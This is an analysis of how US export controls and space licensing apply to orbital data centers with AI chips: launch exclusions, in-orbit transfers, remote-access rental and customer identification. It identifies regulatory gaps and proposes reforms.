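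The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover dual-use goods, software and technology. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover weapons and other military items. Under both sets of rules, launching an item into space is not an export. BIS's *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* lists launching a "spacecraft, launch vehicle, payload, or other item into space" first, and eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* uses the same wording.

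Congress put a similar exclusion in a statute, 51 USC 50919(f), under which a payload does not become an export "because of the launch". Ground Based Space Matters' *ITAR and the FAA's Exclusive Licensing Jurisdiction*, a post on a space-law blog, traces the reasons to the Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984. Private rocket companies were new, no agency had clear authority over them, and the government was making them get arms-export permits as a stopgap. The House Committee on Science and Technology concluded that arms law was never meant for launching commercial goods into space, and that requiring the permits had caused confusion and needless burdens. Congress therefore created a single launch license, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) now issues, and took launches out of export law so that companies would not need a second permit.

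The exclusion thus settled which agency would license rockets. Nothing in that history suggests that Congress considered that a foreign customer might take over a payload years later.

The words "because of the launch" also limit the exclusion. If a company ships a satellite to New Zealand for launch, the shipment is still an export. Since the exclusion is in a statute, BIS cannot abolish it by rewriting its own regulations.

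### Selling a satellite that stays where it is

Selling a satellite can count as an export even if the satellite doesn't move. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a person in the United States also exports a spacecraft by transferring its "registration, control, or ownership" to certain foreign recipients. If the spacecraft can assemble, resupply or service other spacecraft, the transfer is an export when the recipient is in, or is a national of, any other country. For every other spacecraft, the transfer is an export only if that country is in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China, Russia, Iran and around twenty others. A matching clause in the definition of "reexport" covers sellers outside the United States.

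The idea comes from the arms rules, which count the transfer of a listed satellite to any foreign person as an export. From 1999, Congress required the State Department to treat every American satellite as an arms item. It lifted that requirement in 2013, and BIS's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2014) moved most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department. BIS kept the transfer rule but confined it mainly to embargoed countries. Servicing craft presumably stayed under the stricter version because a machine that can grab a satellite to refuel it can also disable it. If Starcloud ever docks modules to a common spine, the assembly vehicles will probably fall under that version too.

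The rule has two gaps that matter for orbital data centers. First, it covers only a "spacecraft". The launch exclusion lists "payload, or other item" separately, so it is hard to argue that the drafters meant "spacecraft" to include them. Second, the rule depends on the buyer's location or nationality, while BIS's chip rules also depend on where the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. A Singapore company with a Chinese parent clearly falls under the chip rules, but whether it is a Chinese "national" under the spacecraft rule is open to argument.

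### Jurisdiction over a chip and the events that need a license

A chip that is subject to the EAR remains so in orbit. An item is subject to the EAR if it is in the United States, or if it is of US origin, wherever it is. Foreign-made items can also be subject to the EAR if they contain enough American content or if a factory made them with certain American technology. The technology test matters here because TSMC fabricates most of Nvidia's GPUs in Taiwan. BIS applies that test through more than a dozen foreign direct product rules, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026). Jurisdiction also does not lapse with time. When three commenters on the spacecraft rules that BIS proposed in 2013 asked about items that had already left the United States, BIS replied in 2014 that the new rules applied "regardless of their geographic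 location or when they were originally exported".

But BIS requires a license only when something happens to the item. There are three such events, and apart from the spacecraft transfer rule and the release of technology or source code to foreigners, the EAR defines them all by country:

- An export sends an item out of the United States.
- A reexport sends it from one foreign country to another.
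- An in-country transfer changes its end use or end user "within the same foreign country".

Suppose a Texas company launches 72 GPUs and two years later transfers ownership of them to a firm in Malaysia, but keeps the satellite. The launch was not an export. The change of ownership is not a reexport, because the chips have not gone from one foreign country to another, and it is not an in-country transfer, because orbit is not a country. The GPUs are still subject to the EAR, but nothing has happened that would require a license.

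BIS could try to close the gap by interpreting its rules to treat a satellite as being in its state of registry. It has done something similar in a 2024 rule, which, according to Thomson Reuters, clarified that shipping goods to a launch platform in international waters is an export to the country that controls the platform. Treating satellites this way would help with one on Luxembourg's register, because a new user of its chips would be a new user "within" Luxembourg. But it wouldn't help with an American-registered satellite, because the chips would count as still being in the United States, and giving a foreigner the use of hardware inside the United States is not an export.

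One existing rule, General Prohibition 10, does apply in orbit. It bars anyone from selling, financing, using, storing or servicing an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has broken the export rules in connection with it. The builder who bought GPUs from a smuggler therefore commits a new violation by running them, and a ground station or lender that knowingly helps might too. BIS defines knowledge broadly. Morgan Lewis describes a $140 million settlement in July 2025, the first to rest on an exporter's "reason to know", including awareness of a high probability. But the prohibition requires an earlier or intended violation, so it doesn't cover the Malaysian example, which involves neither.

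### How BIS classifies a satellite full of chips

Every item on the EAR's control list has an export control classification number (ECCN), which helps determine where it can go without a license. Advanced AI chips are in 3A090, and computers and circuit boards that contain them are in 4A090. Most commercial spacecraft and their specially designed parts are in 9A515.

The chip entries depend on total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations a chip can do each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or roughly 15,800. The most tightly controlled group, 3A090.a, starts at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for chips that pack their performance into a small area.

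An exporter first checks whether the spacecraft is on the State Department's munitions list. According to FAA's *Export Control Reform Spacecraft/Satellites* (2014), a set of official slides, that list includes any satellite that can "autonomously track ground, airborne, missile, or space objects in real-time" with imaging, infrared, radar or laser systems. Using a GPU to look for boats in a stream of pictures is close to this, so a satellite with its own camera and enough computing power to follow ships might be an arms item. A satellite that only processed other satellites' pictures probably would not be. In October 2024, the State Department proposed to drop the control on satellites that track ground vehicles and aircraft, according to Akin Gump's *First Significant Changes in Over a Decade to US Export Controls* (2024).

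If the satellite is not an arms item, it falls under 9A515. A GPU bought for it is not classified as a spacecraft part, because the catch-all entry for parts, 9A515.x, excludes microelectronic circuits. Separate entries cover radiation-hardened circuits, but only those rated or specified to withstand very high doses (500,000 rads for the stricter entry). Ordinary GPUs have no such rating.

The computer around the GPU is harder to classify. Nvidia designed Kyber Galaxy for spacecraft, and a complete computer is more than a circuit, so it might belong in 9A515.x as a specially designed part, but it also contains the chips that define 4A090. The order of review puts the spacecraft entries first, which favors 9A515.x, but a careful exporter would still be uncertain enough to ask BIS for a ruling. The 2014 spacecraft controls require a license for every country except Canada, with exceptions for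 allies, while the chip controls apply to fewer countries.

Once the computer is inside a finished satellite, BIS normally classifies the satellite as a whole. Under its long-standing interpretation for machinery, the license for a complete machine also covers its normal built-in components. An exported orbital data center is therefore a 9A515 spacecraft, and its GPUs need no separate license. This makes sense for a weather satellite with one small processor, but it also means that a spacecraft specialist may review the export of an AI1, even though the chips are the reason that satellite exists.

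### The chip rules in December 2026

BIS has changed these rules twice in 2026. In January it eased sales to China by moving chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (BIS, 2026). According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, the change applies only to exports from the United States, and the seller must certify that American customers have enough supply, that a US third party has tested the chips, and that the buyer has safeguards against unauthorized remote access. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) explains that the policy carries out an announcement by President Trump that also promised the government a 25 percent payment.

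BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, added a license requirement for five countries from which BIS thinks chips are likely to be diverted, and another for data centers that serve Chinese companies. It also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 plan to license advanced chips worldwide that BIS had never enforced.

| Destination or customer | Rule for the most advanced chips and computers |
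|---|---|
| China and Macau | License; case-by-case review up to H200 level if shipped from the US, otherwise presumption of denial |
| Company with headquarters or ultimate parent in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever it operates | License |
| Other countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 (including Russia, Vietnam and Gulf states) | License, with a few exceptions |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | License, unless the recipient is a US company or its subsidiary and the seller files reports |
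| Data center anywhere that supplies D:5 or Macau companies with significant compute | License, case by case |
| Elsewhere, such as South Korea or Luxembourg | No license for the destination alone |

"Significant" compute means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that sites count together if a network lets them share work as a unified whole, which fairly describes satellites joined by laser. Nvidia rates a Rubin GPU at 35,000 to 50,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so a satellite with 72 of them would have a TPP of roughly 10 to 14 million. One or two satellites working for Chinese companies could therefore cross the threshold.

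BIS applies the requirement to data centers "wherever located", which could well include orbit. But someone still has to export, reexport or transfer the chips in-country. The rule covers a later change of customers only if that change is itself a reexport or an in-country transfer, so it has the same gap as the older rules once the hardware is in space. (Whether renting out time on the chips is an export is a separate question.)

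### Six cases

| Case | License needed? | Deciding rule |
|---|---|---|
| US chip on a US satellite launched from Texas | No | Launch exclusion, EAR 734.18(a)(1) |
| Same satellite shipped to New Zealand for launch | Yes, unless an exception for allies applies | Shipment abroad is an export, EAR 734.13(a)(1) |
| Chips sold to a foreign satellite maker | Depends on the maker's country and parent | Chip rules for 3A090 and 4A090 |
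| US satellite sold in orbit to a Chinese buyer | Yes, and BIS would refuse | Spacecraft transfer rule, EAR 734.13(a)(3)(ii) |
| Hosted payload sold in orbit, satellite not sold | Apparently not | None of the three events occurs |
| Foreign-built satellite with US chips | Not for the launch; probably for a later sale to China | Reexport rules |

The Texas case applies to Starmind. SpaceX can buy any number of Nvidia's chips and launch them without ever applying to BIS. The chips remain subject to the EAR, but nobody has exported them, so BIS has no license to attach conditions to.

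If the same satellite is launched from New Zealand, it becomes an export as soon as it departs for the launch site. New Zealand is on BIS's list of close allies, so the company could probably use License Exception STA (Strategic Trade Authorization), which replaces the license with paperwork, including the recipient's written consent to US inspections. The company would also need the State Department's approval for its engineers to help fit the satellite to the rocket. According to the FAA slides, Americans who give a foreign launch company such help are providing a "defense service", regardless of who made or owns the satellite.

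These requirements are lighter for some allies than for others. In 2024 BIS removed the license requirement for certain remote-sensing and servicing spacecraft going to Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom (Holland & Knight, 2024). However, the US Space Transportation Policy of August 2026 leaves Canada's export-control status open until mid-December (Boucher, 2026).

US law prohibits launching American commercial satellites from China. Congress put all satellites on the munitions list in the 1990s after two American manufacturers had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed launches. The 2013 act that loosened this control still prohibits sending commercial satellites and related items to China, North Korea or any state sponsor of terrorism, or launching them in those countries or on their rockets. The ban also affects foreign satellites. A European satellite can normally contain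 up to 25 percent controlled American content by value before it becomes subject to the EAR, but for China the limit on spacecraft parts is zero. One commenter on the 2013 proposal asked for the usual 25 percent, and BIS replied in 2014 that the act did not allow it. A European orbital data center with a single American spacecraft part therefore cannot be launched from China.

Chips sold to a foreign satellite maker follow the ordinary chip rules. A South Korean maker needs no license unless its ultimate parent is in a D:5 country or Macau, or the seller knows that the satellites will serve companies with such a parent above the threshold. A Brazilian maker needs a license, as does a Chinese maker, and the best chip the Chinese maker could hope to get is an H200. If BIS licenses H200s for a data center in China, the owner cannot simply install them in a satellite, because changing their end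 use within China is an in-country transfer. A further change of use after launch would not be an in-country transfer.

Sellers may find BIS's guidance on suspicious orders awkward to apply to satellites. One of its warning signs, quoted by Morgan Lewis, is that the "ultimate delivery or installation address is unknown". BIS also recommends extra scrutiny for data centers above 10 megawatts, a threshold that AI1 satellites would pass only as a constellation of at least 84.

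The sale of a spacecraft in orbit to a Chinese buyer is the clearest case. Transferring ownership to a national of a D:5 country is an export even though the spacecraft stays in orbit, and the 2013 act prohibits it.

Brazil is not in D:5, so if Starcloud sold a satellite in orbit to a Brazilian company, the sale would not be an export. Yet Nvidia has needed a license since 19 November to ship that company the same GPU by itself. Starcloud would probably need a license for the command software and technical know-how, which have their own ECCNs, because the buyer could not fly the satellite without them. BIS would then be reviewing the know-how for operating a spacecraft, even though the chips are the reason for controlling exports to Brazil.

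A hosted payload is equipment that uses spare room and power on someone else's satellite for a separate job. Suppose an American company owns a rack of GPUs on an American communications satellite and sells the rack to a Chinese firm. The satellite's registration and ownership do not change, and the same controllers fly it. Under the plain text of the rules, the sale is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer, so it needs no license. This is the largest gap in the current rules. BIS would surely look for a counterargument, and might say that whoever controls the rack controls part of the spacecraft, or that the rack is a "related item" under the 2013 ban. But "control" of a spacecraft most naturally means command of the vehicle, and the ban concerns items that moved from the munitions list to the EAR, which GPUs did not. The Chinese buyer would also need a way to load software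 onto the rack, and sending the buyer controlled software or technology for that purpose could still require a license.

In the earlier example of a foreign-built satellite, the factory is in South Korea, the launch is from New Zealand and the operator is in Luxembourg. The chips reach South Korea without a license. The finished satellite is subject to the EAR if it contains enough controlled American content, and content counts only if it would need a license for the satellite's destination. The GPUs therefore don't count when the satellite goes to New Zealand, but they count in full if the Luxembourg operator later sells it to a Chinese company. Computing hardware is most of the cost of an orbital data center, so it would easily exceed the threshold of 25 percent of the satellite's value if it were all of US origin. The calculation is more complicated for GPUs from Taiwan, because BIS controls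 them under a foreign direct product rule and not by origin. But if the satellite contains even one American spacecraft part, it is subject to the EAR when sold to China. The sale would then be a reexport, and BIS would refuse it.

Morrison Foerster says that under the November rule, a company can no longer rely on the 25 percent allowance if it knows that American chips inside a foreign-made product will go to a data center the rule covers. The South Korean satellite maker must therefore consider who will use the chips before shipping the satellite to New Zealand, while SpaceX does not have to do so when it launches from Texas.

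### How export law could be extended

The most direct reform would be to require a license to launch listed AI chips. The requirement would cover every satellite launched from American soil, and launch is the last chance to inspect the hardware by hand. Congress would have to act, because the 1984 exclusion is in a statute and BIS's powers cover exports, reexports and in-country transfers (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). Congress could exempt American operators that report who uses their chips, as BIS already does for American companies in the five newly controlled countries.

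Under the reform, nearly all the applicants would be American companies with American customers, but the risk comes later, when a foreign buyer takes over the payload. An official who approves a launch in 2027 cannot know who will control the chips in 2031. The reform would also bring back the second permit that Congress abolished in 1984.

BIS could instead start extending the spacecraft transfer rule without action by Congress. The rule could cover any payload that contains 3A090 or 4A090 items, and its definition of "control" could include the power to decide what software the payload runs. Its country list could match the one in the chip rules, so that selling a payload in orbit to a buyer in Brazil would require the same permission as shipping it there. The rule could also take into account the buyer's ultimate parent company. These changes would cover hosted payloads without affecting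 ordinary launches.

The extended rule is the best of the three options because it would require permission when control of the chips passes to someone else, but it too would have weaknesses. BIS would learn of a transfer only if somebody reported it, and would have to distinguish taking control of a payload from renting time on it. After *Loper Bright*, a company might also argue in court that a handover in orbit is none of the three events the statute lets BIS control, though the existing spacecraft rule is open to the same challenge.

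A third approach is to set conditions when the chips are sold. A buyer might promise not to transfer them in orbit without permission, to report any change of user and to accept the location checks proposed in the Chip Security Act. General Prohibition 10 would help enforce these promises, because companies that knowingly serviced the chips after a violation would also be liable. But BIS can attach conditions only where it requires a license or offers an exception from one. SpaceX doesn't need a license or an exception to buy from Nvidia, and a South Korean maker usually doesn't either. Morgan Lewis also warns companies not to rely on standard clauses and self-certifications, and the same caution applies to regulators.

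The strongest objections to licensing launches would come from chip makers. When the Biden administration proposed worldwide licensing, the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the government had not formally consulted the industry and that the rule was "poorly calibrated, uninformed by accurate data, market realities, and industry expertise" (SIA, 2025). It also disputed the government's assurance that the rule would not affect most AI technology. A launch requirement for all 3A090 chips would draw the same complaint, since it would cover chips used to spot wildfires as well as those used to train frontier models.

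Satellite makers object to export controls because, while all American satellites were on the munitions list, a European competitor advertised satellites free of American parts, and customers bought them. They can also cite Holland & Knight's observation that BIS had not denied a license in more than five years for the items it freed from licensing for Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. This suggests that the requirement had mostly caused delay. The record is good evidence against controls on exports to close allies, but weaker evidence against a rule for payload sales to riskier buyers, because companies rarely apply for licenses that they expect BIS to refuse.

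Anyone who wants BIS to clarify how its rules apply in orbit can comment on the November rule until 19 January 2027. A separate revision of the space controls went to the White House for review in June 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Space-Related Export Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

European export law has less reach after launch than American law. The EU's dual-use regulation defines the export of goods mainly by customs procedure, so it applies when they leave the EU's customs territory. French Guiana is inside that territory, so a satellite built in Toulouse does not leave it on the way to the launch site at Kourou. The EAR still applies when goods pass from one foreign owner to another. The EU's regulation and the older version that Great Britain kept after Brexit generally do not, and neither has a counterpart to the American rule on transferring a spacecraft.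 France instead regulates such a sale under its space law, which requires an operator there to get the government's authorization before handing control of a satellite to somebody else, whatever the buyer's nationality.

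## Remote use: whether renting a computer in orbit is an export

A foreign company can use American chips in orbit without buying a satellite or a payload, by renting time on one. Remote access, which means using an item over a network from another location, is the only way anyone can use an orbital data center. US export law has generally not treated renting out computers as an export. BIS narrowed that position in November 2026, but the change is poorly suited to satellites.

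### Four things that can cross a border

When a company in Shenzhen trains a model on someone else's GPUs, four things may cross a border. The first is the chip, if the provider's data center is abroad. The second is any software the provider sends the customer. The third is the finished model, which travels back as a file of weights, the numbers set by training. The fourth is the computing service itself, in which the chips do arithmetic on the customer's instructions without the customer ever possessing them.

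| What crosses | Does US export law control it in December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Chip | Yes, when someone exports, reexports or transfers it in-country |
| Software | Yes, if the customer gets a copy of a controlled program; generally no, if the customer only uses it on the provider's machine |
| Model weights | No entry of their own; rules on weapons and military end uses can still apply |
| Computing service | Not by itself; some limits depend on the customer, the purpose and where the chips are |

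Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS treats sending code abroad, or offering it for download there, as an export. BIS does not treat foreigners' use of a program on an American server as an export, provided they receive no code, license key or controlled technology. The same probably applies to a customer who runs Nvidia's software on an American satellite without downloading it.

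The AI Diffusion Rule, published as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), briefly placed a separate control on the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Cloud providers were supposed to ask, in some cases, whether a customer intended to export the model it had trained, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). BIS deleted the entry for weights when it repealed the rule in November.

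### BIS's position on cloud computing

In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could therefore legally rent thousands of them in Virginia or Malaysia. Treasury sanctions cover services as well as goods, so an American operator could not rent a satellite to a company in Tehran. Morgan Lewis points out, however, that no such comprehensive embargo applies to China.

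BIS qualified its position in May 2025 without withdrawing it. In a policy statement on AI models, it warned that training them on advanced chips could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction in China and other arms-embargoed countries. "Catch-all" rules already require a license for any item subject to the EAR if the exporter knows it is going to such a use. BIS's guidance for chip sellers lists, as one warning sign, a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China.

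One catch-all rule applies even when nobody exports anything. Without a license, "US persons", which include American companies and citizens, may not support these weapons programs, or military intelligence in China and certain other countries. Support includes performing a service, so if an American operator knows that its customer is training a model for Chinese military intelligence, renting to that customer without a license is illegal wherever the chips are.

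The rule has two large limits. It depends on what the operator knows, and its intelligence provisions cover military agencies, not civilian ones such as China's Ministry of State Security. In August 2026, Republican and Democratic lawmakers asked the Trump administration to extend the rule to Chinese and Russian civilian agencies (The Straits Times, *US lawmakers urge Trump to ban Americans from aiding Chinese security agencies*, 2026). An ordinary Chinese AI company with no known military customer would still be free to rent a computer in orbit.

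The November rule on data centers addresses such companies by regulating the chips rather than the service. If a data center first takes on large Chinese customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator must get a license, because BIS regards the change of use as a transfer. Data centers that already had such customers must get one within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions". The rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media.

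Calling this a transfer is unusual, since the chips stay in the same racks with the same owner. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier deployments as contestable. A company challenging the rule could also cite the senators who want to change the underlying statute. *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), from the Office of Senator Dave McCormick, states that the 2018 export control act does not explicitly address remote access.

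### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress could avoid that dispute by passing the *Remote Access Security Act*, which would make remote access subject to control in its own right, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. The House passed the act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's page on it, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Congress Docket's page on the act lists its arrival in the Senate on 13 January as the last action, and there is no sign that it has since become law. BIS based the November rule on exports and transfers, as it would have to without the act.

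The House bill would let BIS regulate access by any foreign person, over any network, to an item under US jurisdiction. The Secretary of Commerce would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The user and the item must be in different places, but the item can be anywhere. The definition therefore covers a GPU in orbit, even if it was never exported, although the definition doesn't mention space.

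Four senators introduced a narrower *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) in December 2025. It covers only items on the control list and users linked to a few countries, including China and Russia. It also applies only to cloud infrastructure services, meaning rented processors on which customers install their own software. The risk must be "demonstrated", and the power would expire after ten years.

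That last restriction matters most in orbit. Nvidia markets its computer for Starmind as inference hardware, and many operators may therefore run a model themselves and sell the answers. A company that accepted a customer's radar images and returned the positions of ships would not be renting out infrastructure, so the Senate bill would probably not cover it.

Both bills would allow BIS to require licenses but would not oblige it to. Passing either one would not change whether a company can legally rent a satellite to a Chinese customer until BIS issued regulations.

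### One rental, step by step

Suppose a Texas company operates a US-registered satellite that it launched from Texas with 72 Rubin GPUs aboard. An AI company in Shenzhen with no known military ties rents the whole satellite for three months to train a model. It sends its program and data over the internet to a ground station in Chile, whose Chilean owner transmits them to the satellite.

The Texas company holds the chips throughout. If it sold the computing time directly, it also knows the customer. The Chilean company knows it has a contract with a satellite operator in Texas but may never have heard of the company in Shenzhen.

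| Step | Rule that might apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Launch from Texas | Export license for chips | None needed, because a launch is not an export |
| Rental contract | BIS's cloud opinion | Computing capacity is not subject to the EAR |
| Upload through Chile | Controls on software and technology | None on the customer's own Chinese program and data |
| Training | November data center rule | Does not apply, because nobody exports or transfers the chips |
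| Training | Limits on support by US persons | Apply only if the operator knows of a prohibited end use |
| Return of the weights | Former control on weights | Repealed |

The law fails at the training step. One or two satellites of this size are enough to cross the November rule's threshold. If the same chips were in Malaysia, the operator would then need a license to take on this customer, but in orbit the new use is not an in-country transfer. The threat of future export restrictions also has little effect on a company that buys its chips in the United States and launches them from there.

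Whether the operator needs a license depends on details unrelated to the risk. Under the November rule, it would have needed one if it had already signed the Shenzhen contract when it shipped the satellite to New Zealand for launch, but not if it signed the contract a week after launch.

The old control on weights would not have helped either. A set of 72 GPUs, each capable of 35,000 trillion operations per second, can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁸ per second in total, so it would need some 460 days at full speed to reach the rule's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A three-month rental is therefore long enough to train a useful model that the rule would not have covered.

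The operator may not know who its customer is. If the Shenzhen company bought its computing time through a reseller in Singapore, the operator might see only the reseller's name and a stream of encrypted data. BIS defines knowledge broadly, so the operator could not safely ignore obvious clues, but a careful reseller would leave few. The limits on US persons do little when the operator has no reason to suspect the customer's purpose.

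### What orbit changes

LaRivee and Petit (2026) make a broad version of the loophole claim in their paper for the Atlantic Council think tank, *In space, everyone can hear you stream*. They argue that no legal framework governs data in orbit and warn that "the skies could become a tax haven for data". They imagine a company backed by Gulf investors that routes data across both Starlink and a Chinese satellite network, under a private contract that outsiders cannot see.

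The Shenzhen company could rent the same GPUs from a data center on the ground in Virginia, and the November rule would not apply there either, because the chips would not leave the United States.

| Where the chips are | Does taking on a large Chinese customer later need a license? | Is there a host government? |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | No | Yes, the United States |
| Malaysia | Yes, above the threshold | Yes, Malaysia |
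| American satellite launched from Texas | No | No, but the United States has jurisdiction |
| Foreign-registered satellite with American chips | Apparently not | No, but the state of registry has jurisdiction |

American satellites therefore have the same gap as American buildings. Foreign satellites are the new problem. In November BIS closed the gap for foreign data centers on the ground, and its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the targets as data centers "in third countries". A company in Luxembourg that bought its chips with no Chinese customers in view could take on Chinese customers after launch and probably avoid the new rule. The gap thus remains in orbit, but only for operators that can afford to launch a data center.

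Enforcement is somewhat harder in orbit even where the law is the same. Officials can visit a data center in Malaysia, and its power company and landlord may notice what goes on there. BIS can also put pressure on host governments. It warned in November that it might impose import restrictions or new license requirements for chips on countries that tolerate evasion. A satellite has no host government. The United States can press the state of registry instead, but that state is less able to check for evasion because its officials cannot enter the data center.

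Through Starlink's network, a satellite could serve someone with a small dish and no ground station nearby. The Shenzhen company doesn't need this direct link, because it can reach a ground station anywhere over the internet, and an unlicensed dish in China would be risky to own. Direct links are more valuable to users in the field, such as ships or military units, and to those who want to avoid a monitored network.

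The route to the ground can also change from minute to minute. A constellation with laser links may send one batch of a customer's results down to Chile and the next to Norway, so no single ground-station country sees the whole service. US law already accommodates such routing for controlled software and technology. Sending them through a third country with end-to-end encryption is not an export to that country if certain conditions are met.

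The last difference is that one company may own the chips, the network and the dishes. LaRivee and Petit want the US government to review whether SpaceX's role in critical space infrastructure amounts to a monopoly. Such a company has fewer outside partners who might notice a suspicious customer. But it has more information than a normal cloud provider, including the account and location of every dish on its network, so a regulator could get complete records from one company. Single ownership probably helps with customer checks as long as the owner cooperates.

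### Identifying customers

The United States appears to have no general rule requiring cloud providers to identify their customers. The Commerce Department proposed one for foreign customers of American providers in January 2024, but seems never to have finalized it. Existing duties to check customers are indirect. Under the November rule, data centers and chip exporters must investigate their customers' ownership to find out whether they need a license. Morgan Lewis notes that companies in China that buy licensed chips must also screen their own customers. An American satellite operator that never applies for an export license has neither duty.

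Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar proposed a lighter approach in June 2026. Their Cloud Security Act would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to Prokerala's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). Gottheimer said China should not get around export controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". But the rental would remain legal under his bill, and a provider that reported a customer might lose that customer. The bill would mainly help companies that already want to report something but are unsure whether they may.

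A mandatory check would be more useful. Before a customer could load programs onto a large number of chips, the operator would have to verify the customer's name, headquarters and ultimate parent, and a reseller would have to pass on the same details. The threshold should be well below 12 million TPP and should apply to the combined total of all accounts with the same parent, so that a customer couldn't avoid the check by dividing one large job among several subsidiaries. People who only send questions to a chatbot should be exempt, because checking millions of them would cost a lot and reveal little.

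Cloud companies have reasonable objections. *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers* (Wang, 2026) reported before the November rule that such controls could add to the compliance work of providers in Southeast Asia. Morgan Lewis argues that data centers are not police or banks and that many of their judgments about customers will be wrong. It adds that Chinese customers may be unable to acknowledge in a contract that American export rules apply to them. The Senate's remote access bill would require a report on how to protect privacy, reduce compliance costs and speed up licensing, and consultation on the competitiveness of American cloud companies.

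Morrison Foerster suggests that operators of linked data centers consider separating the compute that serves customers from D:5 countries and Macau. This would cost more for a constellation than for a building. A company on the ground might set aside one hall, but a satellite operator would have to set aside whole satellites or partition its network, and would lose some of the flexibility that makes a constellation efficient. Refusing large customers from these countries may be cheaper. Checking customers' names costs little by comparison, at least when an operator rents out whole satellites to a few dozen companies.

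Ground stations look like a natural place to check customers, because they are on some country's territory and need that country's permission to transmit. But the Chilean station in the example sees only encrypted traffic from a satellite operator. To identify the company in Shenzhen, it would have to ask the operator, which would be answering the same question that a regulator could have put to it directly. (A government can also cut a station's link as a punishment, which doesn't require the station to know anything about the customers.)

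A better rule for ground stations would copy how banks deal with one another. A bank that handles payments for a foreign bank asks whether that bank checks its depositors, rather than interviewing each depositor itself. Chile could likewise let its stations work only with satellite operators that verify their customers and keep records. This would also cover foreign operators that never deal with BIS. But an operator with laser links could avoid the rule by sending its traffic down to another country, so the rule would need support from most of the countries with well-placed stations, or from the few whose customers the operator depends on.

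## Licensing: what existing space licences examine

Any duty to identify customers or declare chips needs a legal basis, and a government can most easily impose such a duty when it gives an operator permission to start. A space licence covers launching, operating or communicating with a space object, and the government can fine a company that breaks the licence conditions or withdraw its licence.

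The United States issues separate licences for a satellite's launch rocket, its radio and any camera it carries, rather than one licence for operating the satellite.

### Three permissions from three agencies

| | FCC | FAA | NOAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it licenses | Radio transmitters and receivers | Launches, with a review of the payload | Systems that take images of the Earth |
| Legal basis | Communications Act of 1934 | Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 | Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 |
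| Main questions | Interference, debris, foreign ownership | Danger to the public; whether the payload has its other permits; national security and foreign policy | What the sensors can see, and whether similar images are already on sale |
| Typical conditions | Frequencies, altitudes, deadlines, disposal | How and when the rocket flies | Limits on taking or releasing images |
| Does it ask what the computer will do? | No | Partly | No |

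The Communications Act forbids anyone under US jurisdiction to transmit by radio without an FCC license. The Act doesn't mention debris, but in 2004 the FCC reasoned that debris can disrupt satellites and therefore affects the "larger and more effective use of radio", which Congress had told it to encourage. The FCC has required a debris plan from every applicant since.

A company also needs the FCC's consent to transfer a license. If Starcloud sold a satellite to a Brazilian company that wanted to keep the American license, the FCC would examine the buyer even though the sale is not an export. It would not examine the sale of a rack of GPUs aboard someone else's satellite, because the radio license would not be transferred.

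An operator needs a license from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) only if its satellite takes pictures. A company that makes radar images therefore needs one, but a second company that searches those images for lifeboats or warships generally does not.

### How far the FAA's payload review reaches

The Federal Aviation Administration comes closest to asking about computing. It licenses launches from American soil and launches by American companies abroad, and it reviews the payload before each one. Under section 450.43 of its regulations, which dates from 2020, the applicant describes the payload's function, its owner and operator, any foreign ownership, its planned operations over its lifetime, and any encryption of the data it stores or transmits. The FAA consults the Defense and State Departments, among others. It approves the payload only if the owner has all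 other required permits and the launch would not jeopardize public safety, national security, foreign policy or the country's international obligations.

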